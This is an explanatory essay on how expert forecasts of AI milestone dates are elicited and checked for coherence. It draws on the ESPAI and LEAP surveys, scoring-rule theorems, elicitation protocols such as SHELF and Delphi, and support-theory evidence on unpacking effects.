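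The theorem can be shown geometrically for squared error. Each forecast is a point, with the 2030 probability on the horizontal axis and the 2035 probability on the vertical. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). A coherent forecast is a weighted average of these outcomes, so the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The adviser's point, (0.40, 0.30), lies just outside the triangle. The triangle's nearest point is (0.35, 0.35), and moving there brings her closer to all three corners. Hess and Levine restate the theorem to include the size of the gain, which for squared error is at least the squared distance moved. The squared distance here is 0.005, which equals the margin in the first and last rows of the table.

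The guarantee applies only to the total penalty, so a single answer can get worse. If the machine arrives by 2030, the move to 35% makes the adviser's answer for 2030 worse but improves her answer for 2035 by slightly more.

Critics first objected to Joyce's conditions for measuring accuracy. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, argued that two of them were implausible and that the proof failed without them. Defenders now usually assume a proper scoring rule instead. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the result holds even for many rules that don't add up a penalty for each event.

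*Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* argues more generally that any proof of this kind must implicitly assume its conclusion. The definition of a proper rule does weigh outcomes by their probabilities, so the proof may not persuade someone who rejects probability altogether. But forecasters who have agreed to squared-error scoring still have a reason to be coherent, because incoherent answers needlessly worsen their scores.

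Another difficulty is that different scoring rules can favour different replacements for a beaten forecast. Richard Pettigrew discusses a version of this objection that goes back to Aaron Bronfman. Joyce replies that someone whose forecast is beaten is not obliged to adopt one of the forecasts that beat it. The difficulty hardly arises in the adviser's case, because 35% and 35% also scores better in all three outcomes under the logarithmic score, the other common proper rule.

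The most important objection for expert surveys is that the coherent forecasts that beat an incoherent one may conflict with the forecaster's evidence. Suppose the adviser has excellent grounds for her 40% by 2030 but made a slip on 2035. The sensible correction is to raise the 2035 figure to 40% or more. But 40% and 40% doesn't beat her original forecast in every outcome, because its penalty is 0.32 against 0.25 if no machine arrives by 2035. Every coherent forecast that beats hers in all three outcomes lowers the 2030 figure, which she has good reason to keep. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a general worry of this kind in 2012. Meacham recounts it along with the replies of Pettigrew and Joyce, who hold that the pursuit of accuracy can also justify respecting the evidence. Whichever side is right, the theorem shows that an incoherent forecast contains a mistake but doesn't show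 where it is.

### Disagreement between experts

If one expert gives a 20% chance that a machine electrician will exist by 2035 and another gives 70%, they can both be coherent. Philosophers dispute whether a body of evidence permits only one rational opinion. If it does, and the two experts have the same evidence, at least one has misjudged it, but that doesn't mean either has contradicted herself.

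Different experts' answers can be incoherent when a reader treats them as one person's. Hess and Levine use the same mathematics for conflicts within one person's answers and conflicts between experts. This is convenient for combining a crowd's answers into a single forecast, but it can mislead someone who wants to know whether experts reason well. Surveys often put different questions to different respondents, so two published medians can contradict each other even if no respondent holds contradictory beliefs.

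In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 ESPAI respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. About 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Most respondents therefore thought their view differed at least moderately from the typical researcher's, and they can keep that view without violating the rules of probability.

### Changing one's mind

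An expert who raises her forecast from 45% this year to 80% next year has not contradicted herself, because she may have learned something in between. But coherence limits how she can expect her forecast to change.

An expert's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. For example, the expert who gives a 45% chance that a machine electrician will arrive by the end of 2035 might revise her forecast if a large trial of wiring robots were due to report next year. She gives the trial a 30% chance of success, and will raise her forecast to 80% if it succeeds or lower it to 30% if it fails. Of 100 futures, 30 contain a successful trial, and a machine electrician arrives by the end of 2035 in 24 of those. The other 70 contain a failed trial, and a machine electrician arrives by then in 21 of those. That makes 45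 in all, the same as her forecast today. The two figures should agree because they count the same futures.

She can still expect to revise her forecast and know which direction is more likely. Her forecast has a 70% chance of falling by 15 points, balanced by a 30% chance of rising by 35. The same balance explains why her forecast for 2035 drops to 31.25% if 2030 ends without a machine electrician. She sees a 20% chance that the machine will have arrived by then, which would raise her forecast to 100%, and an 80% chance that it won't have, which would cause the drop. The probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is 45%, her current forecast.

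Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance that an AI milestone arrives by 2035 and a 30% chance that a trial succeeds before then. She plans to raise her arrival forecast to 80% if the trial succeeds and lower it to 40% if it fails. These planned forecasts average 52%, weighted by the chance of each result, which is inconsistent with her current 45%. A bettor who knows her plan can exploit this. She sells him a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 if the milestone arrives by 2035, and buys from him for 12 cents a ticket that pays 40 cents if the trial succeeds. Both prices are fair by her current probabilities. After the trial, she buys back the arrival ticket at her new price. She receives 85 cents and pays 92 if the trial succeeds, and receives 45 cents and pays 52 if it fails, so she loses 7 cents either way.

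The philosopher David Lewis devised the general form of this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that it works only against someone who has settled on a faulty plan in advance, and doesn't show that an unplanned change of mind is irrational. The averaging rule also assumes that a forecaster trusts her future self. Christensen imagines a man who has taken a drug that will convince him within the hour that he can fly. He shouldn't raise his confidence now merely because he knows he will soon be sure. An AI researcher who expects to get carried away by next year's publicity has a similar reason to discount her future opinion.

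A large revision is not suspicious in itself, and this includes the 13-year move in ESPAI's HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 waves. The averaging rule allows big surprises as long as forecasters thought them unlikely, and the period between the waves included the launches of OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 and of rival systems from Google and Anthropic. The waves also drew on different samples, so the date could have moved without any respondent changing their mind, although Grace and colleagues found that widening the sample in 2023 had no notable effect.

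The rule also concerns the probability of arrival by a fixed date, whereas ESPAI's headline figure is a median date, which can shift by many years after a small change in probability if the curve is shallow. If a curve rises by half a percentage point a year around its midpoint, raising it by 6.5 points brings the median 13 years closer. Other parts of the 2023 results moved much less. The 10% date for HLMI went from 2029 to 2027, and the dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both waves came forward by one year on average, though 11 moved later.

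A long run of revisions in the same direction by the same people would be better evidence of a fault, unless the passage of time alone explained it. A forecaster who can predict that news will keep pushing her forecast upwards should have raised it already. ESPAI's HLMI date has moved earlier in every wave since the first, but three moves from separate samples are too few to show such a fault.

### Coherent and wrong

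Removing every contradiction from a set of forecasts can make them less accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making a language model's forecasts of world events consistent. One baseline, a language model not specially trained for the task, removed all the violations they measured, but squared error on the original questions rose by about 4%. This doesn't conflict with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees only that some coherent forecast will do better.

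A coherent forecast can be much less accurate than an incoherent one. Suppose a sceptic says at the end of 2026 that a machine has a 1% chance of wiring a new house by the end of 2030, 2% by 2035 and 5% by 2045, which leaves 95% for later or never. These forecasts are coherent, so no set of bets based on them can guarantee him a loss. If a machine wires a new house in 2028, his penalty, the sum of the squared errors for the three dates, is 2.84 out of a possible 3. A colleague who gave 90%, 85% and 88% for the same dates was incoherent, because the probability by 2035 cannot be lower than the probability by 2030, but her penalty is only 0.047. The nearest coherent forecast to hers, 87.5%, 87.5% and 88%, would have reduced it to 0.046.

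## Ways of asking experts

The question format partly determines whether an expert can contradict herself. So far, the expert on machine electricians has given a probability for each of three dates. Researchers could instead give her probabilities and ask for the dates, have her divide 100 points among time windows, ask her a chain of "what if it hasn't happened by then?" questions, or let her shape a curve on a screen. Only some of these formats rule out contradictions about dates.

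### Fixed-years questions

A fixed-years question about her milestone would read, "How likely is it that a machine will be able to wire a new house by the end of 2030? By the end of 2035? By the end of 2045?" For each date in turn, she considers how far robots may have come, and she answers 20%, 45% and 70%.

Asking for the probability that a milestone will be reached by each of several fixed dates suits milestones that may never arrive, because an expert can stop at 70% and leave the other 30% unassigned. The answers are also easy to score, since each concerns whether an event will have happened by a known date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives a typical example from LEAP, which asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

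A plain form with three boxes for cumulative probabilities will accept 40% for 2030 and 30% for 2035, even though a milestone can't be less likely to have been reached by the later date. The researcher also has to choose the dates before knowing what the expert thinks. An expert who is almost certain that the milestone will be reached within four years would answer 99% for all three dates, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the expert expects it in 2027 or in 2030.

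### Fixed-probabilities questions

The reverse approach is to give the expert probabilities and ask for dates, as in "By what year is there a 10% chance that a machine can wire a new house? A 50% chance? A 90% chance?" To find the 50% date, she can look for the date at which she would be equally willing to bet on an earlier or a later arrival. If her yearly rate is constant within each window, her 10% date is late 2028 and her 50% date is the middle of 2037.

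This format lets experts choose the dates, so one who expects a machine electrician very soon can show exactly how soon. It also fixes the interval probabilities in advance: 10% up to the first date, 40% between the first and second, 40% between the second and third, and 10% after the third. An expert can contradict herself only by putting the dates in the wrong order.

An expert who sees a 15% chance that machines will never wire a house has no 90% date to give, because her cumulative probability never exceeds 85%. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom allowed for this in their 2012–2013 survey by offering every year up to 5000 and a box marked "never". Their 170 respondents gave a median 50% date of 2040 for what Müller and Bostrom called high-level machine intelligence. The survey's definition required only that machines perform as well as a typical human in most professions, so this date isn't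 comparable with ESPAI's dates for HLMI.

ESPAI has no box for "never", but some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" anyway. Grace and colleagues recorded these answers as 100 million years and found that using so large a number did not affect their analysis. Other respondents typed a calendar year instead of a number of years, so the team converted these answers, for example from 2033 to 10.

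### How ESPAI combines the two

ESPAI uses both fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of the respondents to each format and kept them on it throughout to avoid confusion. For each milestone, the fixed-probabilities group received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, described as a small, an even and a high chance, and gave a number of years for each. The fixed-years group received periods of 10, 20 and 50 years and gave a probability for each. AI Impacts describes the other waves as very similar.

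For HLMI, the periods were 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that an earlier survey had introduced the 40 by mistake, and that they kept it for consistency. This was reasonable, because changing it would have made the HLMI results harder to compare over time. But it means that the last window in the fixed-years questions is 20 years long for HLMI and 30 for FAOL, so a respondent with identical views on the two milestones should normally give HLMI a lower final probability.

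By comparing the random halves, the team can see that the two formats produce noticeably different forecasts. Nobody answered in both formats, so the team can't tell whether any individual would have contradicted herself.

Each person who estimated dates for specific tasks was given only four of the 39, so each task received about 250 answers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to wire a new home within 17 years, a later date than for most of the other tasks.

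Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be fully automated, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Since FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable, it can't be more likely by a given date than the automation of surgeons. The order of the questions gave respondents a chance to notice this constraint, but they had to apply it themselves.

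### Points and counters

A researcher can also ask about the windows directly: "Divide 100 points among these possibilities: a machine can first wire a new house by the end of 2030, from 2031 to 2035, from 2036 to 2045, or later or never." The expert gives 20, 25, 25 and 30. If the form requires nonnegative numbers that total 100, her answers satisfy all the rules about dates for a single milestone. Adding the points for successive windows gives the cumulative probabilities.

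The last option is essential because, without it, an expert who doubts that the machine will arrive by 2045 would have to assign her remaining 30 points to windows where she doesn't think they belong. The choice of windows also matters, because people tend to give answers that are biased towards equal shares for whatever categories they see.

The *roulette method*, also known as chips and bins, replaces the points with counters. The expert might receive 20 counters worth 5% each and stack them in one column per window. She would place 4, 5, 5 and 6. The stacks form a picture of her forecast, and she can move counters until it looks right. With 20 counters, she can't express a 2% chance. Windows of different lengths also distort the picture. Her stacks for 2031 to 2035 and for 2036 to 2045 are equally tall, although the second covers twice as many years. Windows of equal length avoid this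 problem.

Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge proposed a method for numerical estimates called SPIES (subjective probability interval estimates) in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010). A person sees the whole range of possible values divided into intervals and gives each a probability, with a total of 100%. The researcher then uses these probabilities to calculate a range that should contain the true value with, say, 90% probability. People who state such a range directly usually make it too narrow. The psychologists found that ranges calculated from SPIES answers contained the true value more often.

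In the large AI surveys, questions whose answers must total 100% have mainly been about kinds of outcome. ESPAI asks respondents to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. LEAP's first wave asked them to divide 100% among six levels of impact that AI might have by 2040, ranging from that of a leading brand of windshield wipers to one comparable to the rise of humans. ESPAI does not use this format for any of its timing questions.

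### Chains of conditional questions

To obtain hazards, the researcher asks: "How likely is it that a machine will be able to wire a new house by the end of 2030? If none can by then, how likely is it that one will by the end of 2035? If none can by then either, how likely is it that one will by the end of 2045?" The expert answers 20%, 31% and 45%. These are the rounded hazards from her original forecast, so they give almost the same cumulative probabilities.

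Any set of hazards produces a coherent curve, so an expert's misunderstanding can go unnoticed. Suppose she overlooks the condition in the second question and gives her unconditional cumulative probability for 2035, which is 45%. The researcher would calculate a 56% chance of arrival by 2035, or 1 − (0.80 × 0.55). If she instead gave her interval probability for 2031 to 2035, which is 25%, the result would be 40%. Both curves are coherent, but neither matches the 45% she believes.

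The questions also require more imagination than the others. To answer the second, the expert has to picture the end of 2030 without a machine electrician and consider what she would infer from the delay about progress in robotics.

Published AI surveys use conditions in other ways. Respondents to LEAP's AGI question give dates on the assumption that the milestone arrives this century. In Müller and Bostrom's survey and ESPAI, respondents estimate the chance that one milestone follows within a set number of years of another. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. To turn such answers into a forecast for 2050, a researcher also needs the same person's forecast for HLMI. For each year in which HLMI could arrive, the researcher multiplies the probability that it arrives that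 year by the chance that explosive progress follows before 2050, and adds up the results.

### Curves on a screen

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, a forecaster can answer "When will a machine first be able to wire a new house?" by adjusting a curve over a line of dates. She moves one control to set the centre and another to set the spread. If she thinks the machine will arrive either soon or much later, she can add a second hump and choose the weight of each. The site shows how much probability lies beyond the last date on the line, and the software ensures the cumulative probability never falls.

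This gives her a complete forecast, including for years she hasn't considered. She may have thought hard about the middle of the curve and accepted whatever the software drew at the ends. Her forecast chance of arrival within the next two years could then depend more on the shape of the software's standard curve than on her opinion.

| Format | Can the cumulative probability fall? | Do the windows and remainder total 100%? | What the answers leave open |
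|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | Yes, unless the form prevents it | Always | Timing within windows and after the last date |
| Fixed probabilities | Only if the dates are out of order | Always | Timing between the dates, and the chance of "never" |
| Points or counters | No | Only if the form requires it | Timing within windows |
| Chain of conditional questions | No | Always | Whether the expert kept the conditions in mind |
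| Curve on a screen | No | Always | Which parts of the curve reflect her opinion |

In the first two rows, the windows' probabilities always add up to 100% because the researcher calculates them by subtraction, but one can still be negative. Each question covers a single milestone, so none of the formats prevents an expert from rating a milestone as more likely than another that it implies.

### Asking how much instead of when

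Some surveys fix a date and ask how far AI will have advanced by then. LEAP's first wave asked for the highest accuracy any AI model would achieve on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. For questions like this, panelists typically give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. They can enter these by dragging points on a chart or typing numbers.

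When experts give percentiles for the best accuracy any model will have reached by a given date, their answers also imply deadline forecasts. If an expert's 75th percentile for the start of 2031 is an accuracy of 90%, she gives a 25% chance that some model will have reached at least 90% by then. The best accuracy so far can't fall over time, so none of her percentiles should fall from one date to the next.

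Summaries of these answers are easy to mistake for probabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 23% of experts expected FrontierMath to be saturated by the end of 2030. This is the share of experts whose median forecast was an accuracy of 90% or more. The panel's probability of saturation could be higher or lower.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a survey that Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran at three AI conferences in 2018. They asked how much paid human work AI could do at given times, and when it could do given shares of that work. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and expected this to reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecasts also gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% of them within 50. One person's answers to the two kinds of question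 have to agree, so someone whose median forecast for ten years from now is 60% of tasks should also give ten years as the time by which AI has a 50% chance of being able to do 60% of tasks.

### Private answers, feedback and revision

When a few experts advise on an important decision, a facilitator can guide them through a structured process instead of just giving them a form. In several established protocols, the experts first answer privately, then see the results and can revise their answers.

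Feedback helps with coherence when it shows experts what their answers imply. Suppose an engineer gives a 10% chance of a machine electrician by 2030, 15% by 2035 and 75% by 2045. His answers are coherent, but they put only 5% on 2031 to 2035 and 60% on the following ten years. They also imply that if no machine electrician exists by the end of 2035, there is a 71% chance of one by 2045. The facilitator can ask what he expects to change around 2035. He should keep his numbers if he has a reason for the jump, and he can correct them if he chose each one separately without noticing it.

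The Delphi technique, an early protocol of this kind, instead gives experts feedback on the group's answers. Rowe (2001) describes a facilitator who sends out several rounds of questionnaires and reports a summary after each, such as the group's average date for an event. The summary represents everyone, not only the most vocal members, and the average from the last round becomes the group's forecast. But an expert can't tell from the group's average date whether her own answers conflict with each other.

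The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, pays more attention to the whole curve. Applied to the date of a machine electrician, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The facilitator gives everyone the same summary of the evidence, and the group agrees on exactly what counts as wiring a house.
2. Each expert privately writes down the earliest and latest plausible dates, then a median date. She then divides the time on each side of the median into two equally likely parts. Alternatively, she places counters in columns.
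3. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves side by side.
4. The experts discuss why their curves differ.
5. The group agrees on one curve that a rational and impartial observer might hold after listening to the discussion.
6. The facilitator reads further probabilities off this curve, and the group adjusts it if any of them look wrong.

The last step exposes implications that nobody stated. If a milestone may never arrive, the facilitator can first ask how likely it is to arrive at all, and then use the steps to elicit its date, supposing that it does. This extra question is needed because asking for a latest plausible date assumes that the milestone will arrive.

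In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert privately gives her lowest plausible, highest plausible and best estimates of each event's probability. She then sees the other experts' answers without their names, discusses the evidence with them, and privately answers again. The facilitator averages the final estimates, so the experts don't have to agree. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022) lists forced consensus among the biases that Delphi and IDEA can reduce. SHELF is more prone to it because its experts have to settle on a single curve. IDEA's weakness for deadline forecasts is that it can treat 2030 and 2035 as separate events, so someone still has to compare the answers.

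Roger Cooke's method, often called the classical model, tests experts' accuracy. Experts usually give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities of interest and for test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. Those whose ranges on the test questions are both reliable and narrow receive more weight in the combined forecast, and poor performers may receive none. A coherence check cannot replace this test, because a coherent forecast can still be badly wrong. For AI milestones, the main difficulty is finding test questions that require similar judgement, because skill at guessing next month's benchmark scores may not carry over to forecasts for 2045.

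The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 came closer to these protocols than most AI surveys do. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Many questions asked for probabilities by 2030, 2050 and 2100. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) reports that months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer. At the end, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

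### What large online surveys leave out

ESPAI has no facilitator, discussion or second round, which lets it include thousands of researchers. A SHELF workshop usually has a handful of experts and may spend hours on one quantity. The ESPAI team did test new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, so it had some chance to catch confusing wording in advance.

LEAP spends more on each expert, paying up to $2,000 a year. In the first three waves, the median expert took 44 minutes to complete each survey of five or six questions. Experts see background information and past data, explain their forecasts in writing, and can win prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. They also shape some of the questions. In the first wave, LEAP asked them to describe AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into options for a forecasting question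 in the second wave. Classical Delphi also begins with an open-ended round.

A second round of discussion and revision would be expensive. If all 339 experts who took part in the first three waves completed a full year of surveys, paying them alone would cost $678,000, and a second round would take much more of their time.

Showing respondents what their answers imply costs far less than the other parts of the protocols, because software could do it without a facilitator or a second session. For example, it could display the 5% chance that a respondent has given for 2031 to 2035, with a question about whether she meant to. This feedback bears more directly on coherence than any other part of the protocols, so it makes little sense for online surveys to omit it along with the expensive parts.

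### Questions that a panel will settle

Awarding prizes for accuracy requires a way to decide what happened, and LEAP prefers to use public data or independent research. If neither is available, it plans to ask panelists on the relevant date for their best estimate of the true value and use the result as the answer. The institute also plans to explore *intersubjective* scoring, which rewards forecasters based on how their answers compare with other people's.

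*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) recommends methods, chiefly *reciprocal scoring*, for questions that are hard to score in the ordinary way, including long-range scenarios. Reciprocal scoring tests how well forecasters predict other forecasters' judgements. The idea is that forecasters who can't check the truth for decades may still have a reason to think carefully if they expect other careful people to reach similar answers.

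Experts can be asked to forecast a vague milestone if someone will later judge whether it has been met. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by certain dates. As with LEAP's AGI question, a low probability may then mean only that the expert expects the judge to be strict.

### The LEAP scenario question

LEAP's corrected scenario forecast came from a question of this kind. The first survey wave described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant; in the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator across creative, corporate and technical work; and in the rapid one, it can surpass the best human minds and workers. Respondents then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for progress by then.

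In November 2025, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, first objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that there was no option for less progress than that. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower futures too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived, but agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching". Without them, a reader could take the 28% as the chance that the slow scenario's particular achievements would come true, when it also covered futures in which AI barely improves.

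Bouchard then pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal separates three questions that the report had confused. The table gives one expert's answers to them. She gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and she expects about 85% of panelists to choose it. If it doesn't happen, both figures are 20%. The first two rows use titotal's numbers, and the third uses similar ones.

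| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | her own judgement | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | (0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.20) | 36% |
| What share of panelists will choose "rapid"? | (0.23 × 0.85) + (0.77 × 0.20) | 35% |

LEAP asked the third question. A footnote in its report described the second question, and the main text presented the results as answers to the first. The answer to the third question also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores such estimates by squared error, which makes the average, 35%, the expert's best answer. If it used the absolute difference instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

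By early December, the institute had reworded the 23% as an expected share of the panel. The new wording matches the question, but respondents may have understood it differently. The scenario descriptions fill several pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question. If most respondents understood it and reasoned like the expert in the table, their average probability of rapid progress was probably below 23%. If most of them instead gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original wording was closer to what they meant.

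The institute's researchers defended the design by arguing that the panel's vote will give them a definite answer to score forecasts against in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that even a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can give an informative forecast of his colleagues' votes. He also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agrees. The first two arguments are good reasons to ask about the vote, but not to leave out the direct question. Two experts can give the same forecast of the vote even though one considers rapid progress plausible and the other just expects many panelists to misjudge it.

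titotal's proposed solution is to ask for both. Experts would first give their own probability for each scenario, which nobody could score. They would then say how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice, or what share of panelists would agree with them if progress did turn out to be rapid. LEAP's AGI question of spring 2026 avoids part of the confusion, because it asks for a genuine probability, though still of a vote.

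## Errors within one expert's answers

The simplest way for an expert to contradict herself about dates is to misread the question. At least one of LEAP's superforecasters misread its scenario question. Experts who read the question correctly can still give inconsistent answers, because the probability they give an event depends partly on how the question describes it, and because few people can judge how a risk builds up over many years without calculating it.

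### Deadlines mistaken for windows

ESPAI respondents in the fixed-years half of the survey give three cumulative probabilities, usually for a milestone being reached within 10, 20 and 50 years. Suppose a respondent enters 50%, 30% and 10% for a machine electrician. Taken literally, these answers make the milestone less likely to be reached within 50 years than within ten, which is impossible. The respondent probably means 50% for the first ten years, 30% for the next ten and 10% for the last thirty. The correct cumulative answers would then be 50%, 80% and 90%.

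Grace and colleagues treated falling probabilities as errors and removed them. Their preprint of the 2023 results reports that 196 participants gave such answers. The journal version reports 206, or 7.5% of the 2,752 respondents to these questions, though only 3% of the answers (555 of 17,793) were falling. In 2022, 38 of 711 respondents (5%) gave such answers.

Most of these answers were probably not typos. The 206 participants gave falling probabilities an average of 2.7 times each, although a typical respondent answered only six or seven questions about timing. The mistake is harder to make in the fixed-probabilities format, where a respondent would have to put dates in the wrong order. If nearly all of the 206 were in the fixed-years half, about 15% of that half made the mistake at least once.

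The team also removed other fixed-years answers from anyone who had given falling probabilities if the three numbers in the answer added up to 100%, because such a total suggests that the person was dividing a whole among three periods. This affected 7 of the 196 participants according to the preprint, but 67 participants and 117 answers according to the journal version. By the journal's count, about a third of the people who gave falling probabilities also gave answers of this kind.

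These rules miss a respondent who gives a separate probability for each time window if those probabilities happen to rise. Suppose he gives 20%, 30% and 50% for a machine electrician and never gives falling probabilities elsewhere in the survey. His answer stays in the data as a cumulative forecast, although he may have meant three separate windows.

| Chance of a machine electrician within | If he meant cumulative probabilities | If he meant windows |
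|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20% | 20% |
| 20 years | 30% | 50% |
| 50 years | 50% | 100% |

The expert's median date is 50 years away if his three numbers are cumulative probabilities and 20 years away if they are probabilities for separate intervals. The researcher cannot tell from the numbers alone which he meant.

Removing every answer that adds up to 100% could discard valid cumulative forecasts, since 20%, 30% and 50% is a sensible one. It would also miss people who give a separate probability for each period but leave some for later or never, such as someone who answers 15%, 20% and 30%. Grace and colleagues' rule is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves an unknown number of misread answers in the data.

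Those answers probably shift the fixed-years results toward later dates. If a respondent reads the boxes as separate time windows and expects the milestone early, his numbers fall and the team removes them. If he expects it late, his numbers rise and the team keeps them, but treating them as cumulative makes his forecast later than he intended. For most milestones, the last window is also three times as long as each of the others, which gives people who think in windows a good reason to put their largest number there.

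### Why naming a window makes it seem likelier

An expert who knows what a window is may still give it too much probability. To explain such errors, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed *support theory* in 1994, in which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. For example, people usually think "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" is more likely than "death due to an accident", although both cover the same deaths. This is the *unpacking effect*. The longer description may remind people of accidents they had overlooked, and it draws attention to those they already knew about.

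In the theory, each description has some amount of *support*, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone weighs description A against the alternative B,

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose an expert has no reason to favour any of four periods for the arrival of a machine electrician: up to 2030, 2031 to 2035, 2036 to 2045, and later or never. Each period has a support of 1 when it is named in a question. If she judged the three alternatives to a period as carefully as the period itself, their combined support would be 3, and she would give each period 25%. But when she is asked about one period, the other three are grouped together as "some other time". If their combined support is then only 2, she gives the named period 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%. Her answers to four such questions, asked separately, would add up to 133%.

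The theory predicts no such excess when there are only two possibilities. If one question is about arrival by the end of 2035 and another is about arrival after 2035 or never, the expert compares the same two descriptions both times, and her answers should add up to 100%.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory in 1997 to separate two ways of unpacking. A researcher could ask a single question about arrival "by the end of 2030, from 2031 to 2035, or from 2036 to 2045", or ask about each window separately and add the answers. Under the original theory, both methods give the same total, but under the revised one, the separate questions can give a higher total. Separate questions are therefore the riskiest format for anyone who plans to add up the answers.

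### Physicians and the survival of one patient

The test of support theory most similar to a forecast divided into time windows comes from medicine. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 67-year-old retired farmer with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. The researchers divided his possible survival into four consecutive periods and randomly assigned each physician to judge the probability of only one.

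| Outcome | Mean probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the total should have been 100%. Each group had so few physicians that the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide (134% to 194%), but all of it is well above 100%. The mean for each outcome was also higher than that outcome's frequency in the medical literature.

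Each physician in this experiment judged only one period, so none contradicted themselves. The experiment therefore shows how asking about a single period can inflate the answer, but not that a physician who saw all four periods together would give probabilities adding up to 164%. A survey that asks only about the chance of a machine electrician arriving between 2031 and 2035 could get an inflated answer in the same way.

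Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the result to attention, since the physicians must have known that the patient might live longer or die sooner, but the question highlighted only one part of a continuous range of survival times. Forecasts of AI milestones have the same structure. An expert who thinks about the early 2030s knows that the milestone could arrive in other years, but she may not stop to consider everything that could delay it past 2035.

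The researchers tested whether people exaggerate the chance of whatever outcome a question asks about, whether or not the alternatives are vague. They asked 149 medical students in Toronto about the same patient. Half judged the chance that he would survive his hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die during it. The means were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If the students had exaggerated whichever outcome they were asked about, the total would have been well above 100%.

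The physicians may have taken the question as a hint that the outcome was a serious possibility, but this is unlikely to explain an excess of 64 points. The students could have taken the same hint, and the researchers had told the physicians that colleagues were judging other outcomes. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that hints may have contributed.

### Unpacking when the total must be 100%

Making experts divide 100% among the options prevents an excessive total, but unpacking can still change their answers. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half divided it among the same options plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis.

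On average, doctors with the short list gave 50% to "none of the above". Doctors with the long list gave 69% to the same possibilities, which their list split into three added diagnoses and "none of the above". The extra 19 points came from the two diagnoses on both lists, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Every doctor's answers were coherent, but the probability they gave a diagnosis depended on which others were listed.

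Time windows could have the same effect. Suppose a researcher asks experts to divide 100 points between arrival by 2035 and "later or never". If she splits the second category into the late 2030s, the 2040s, the second half of the century and "after 2100 or never", experts will probably give fewer points to arrival by 2035. The points will still add up to 100, so checking the total would not reveal the shift.

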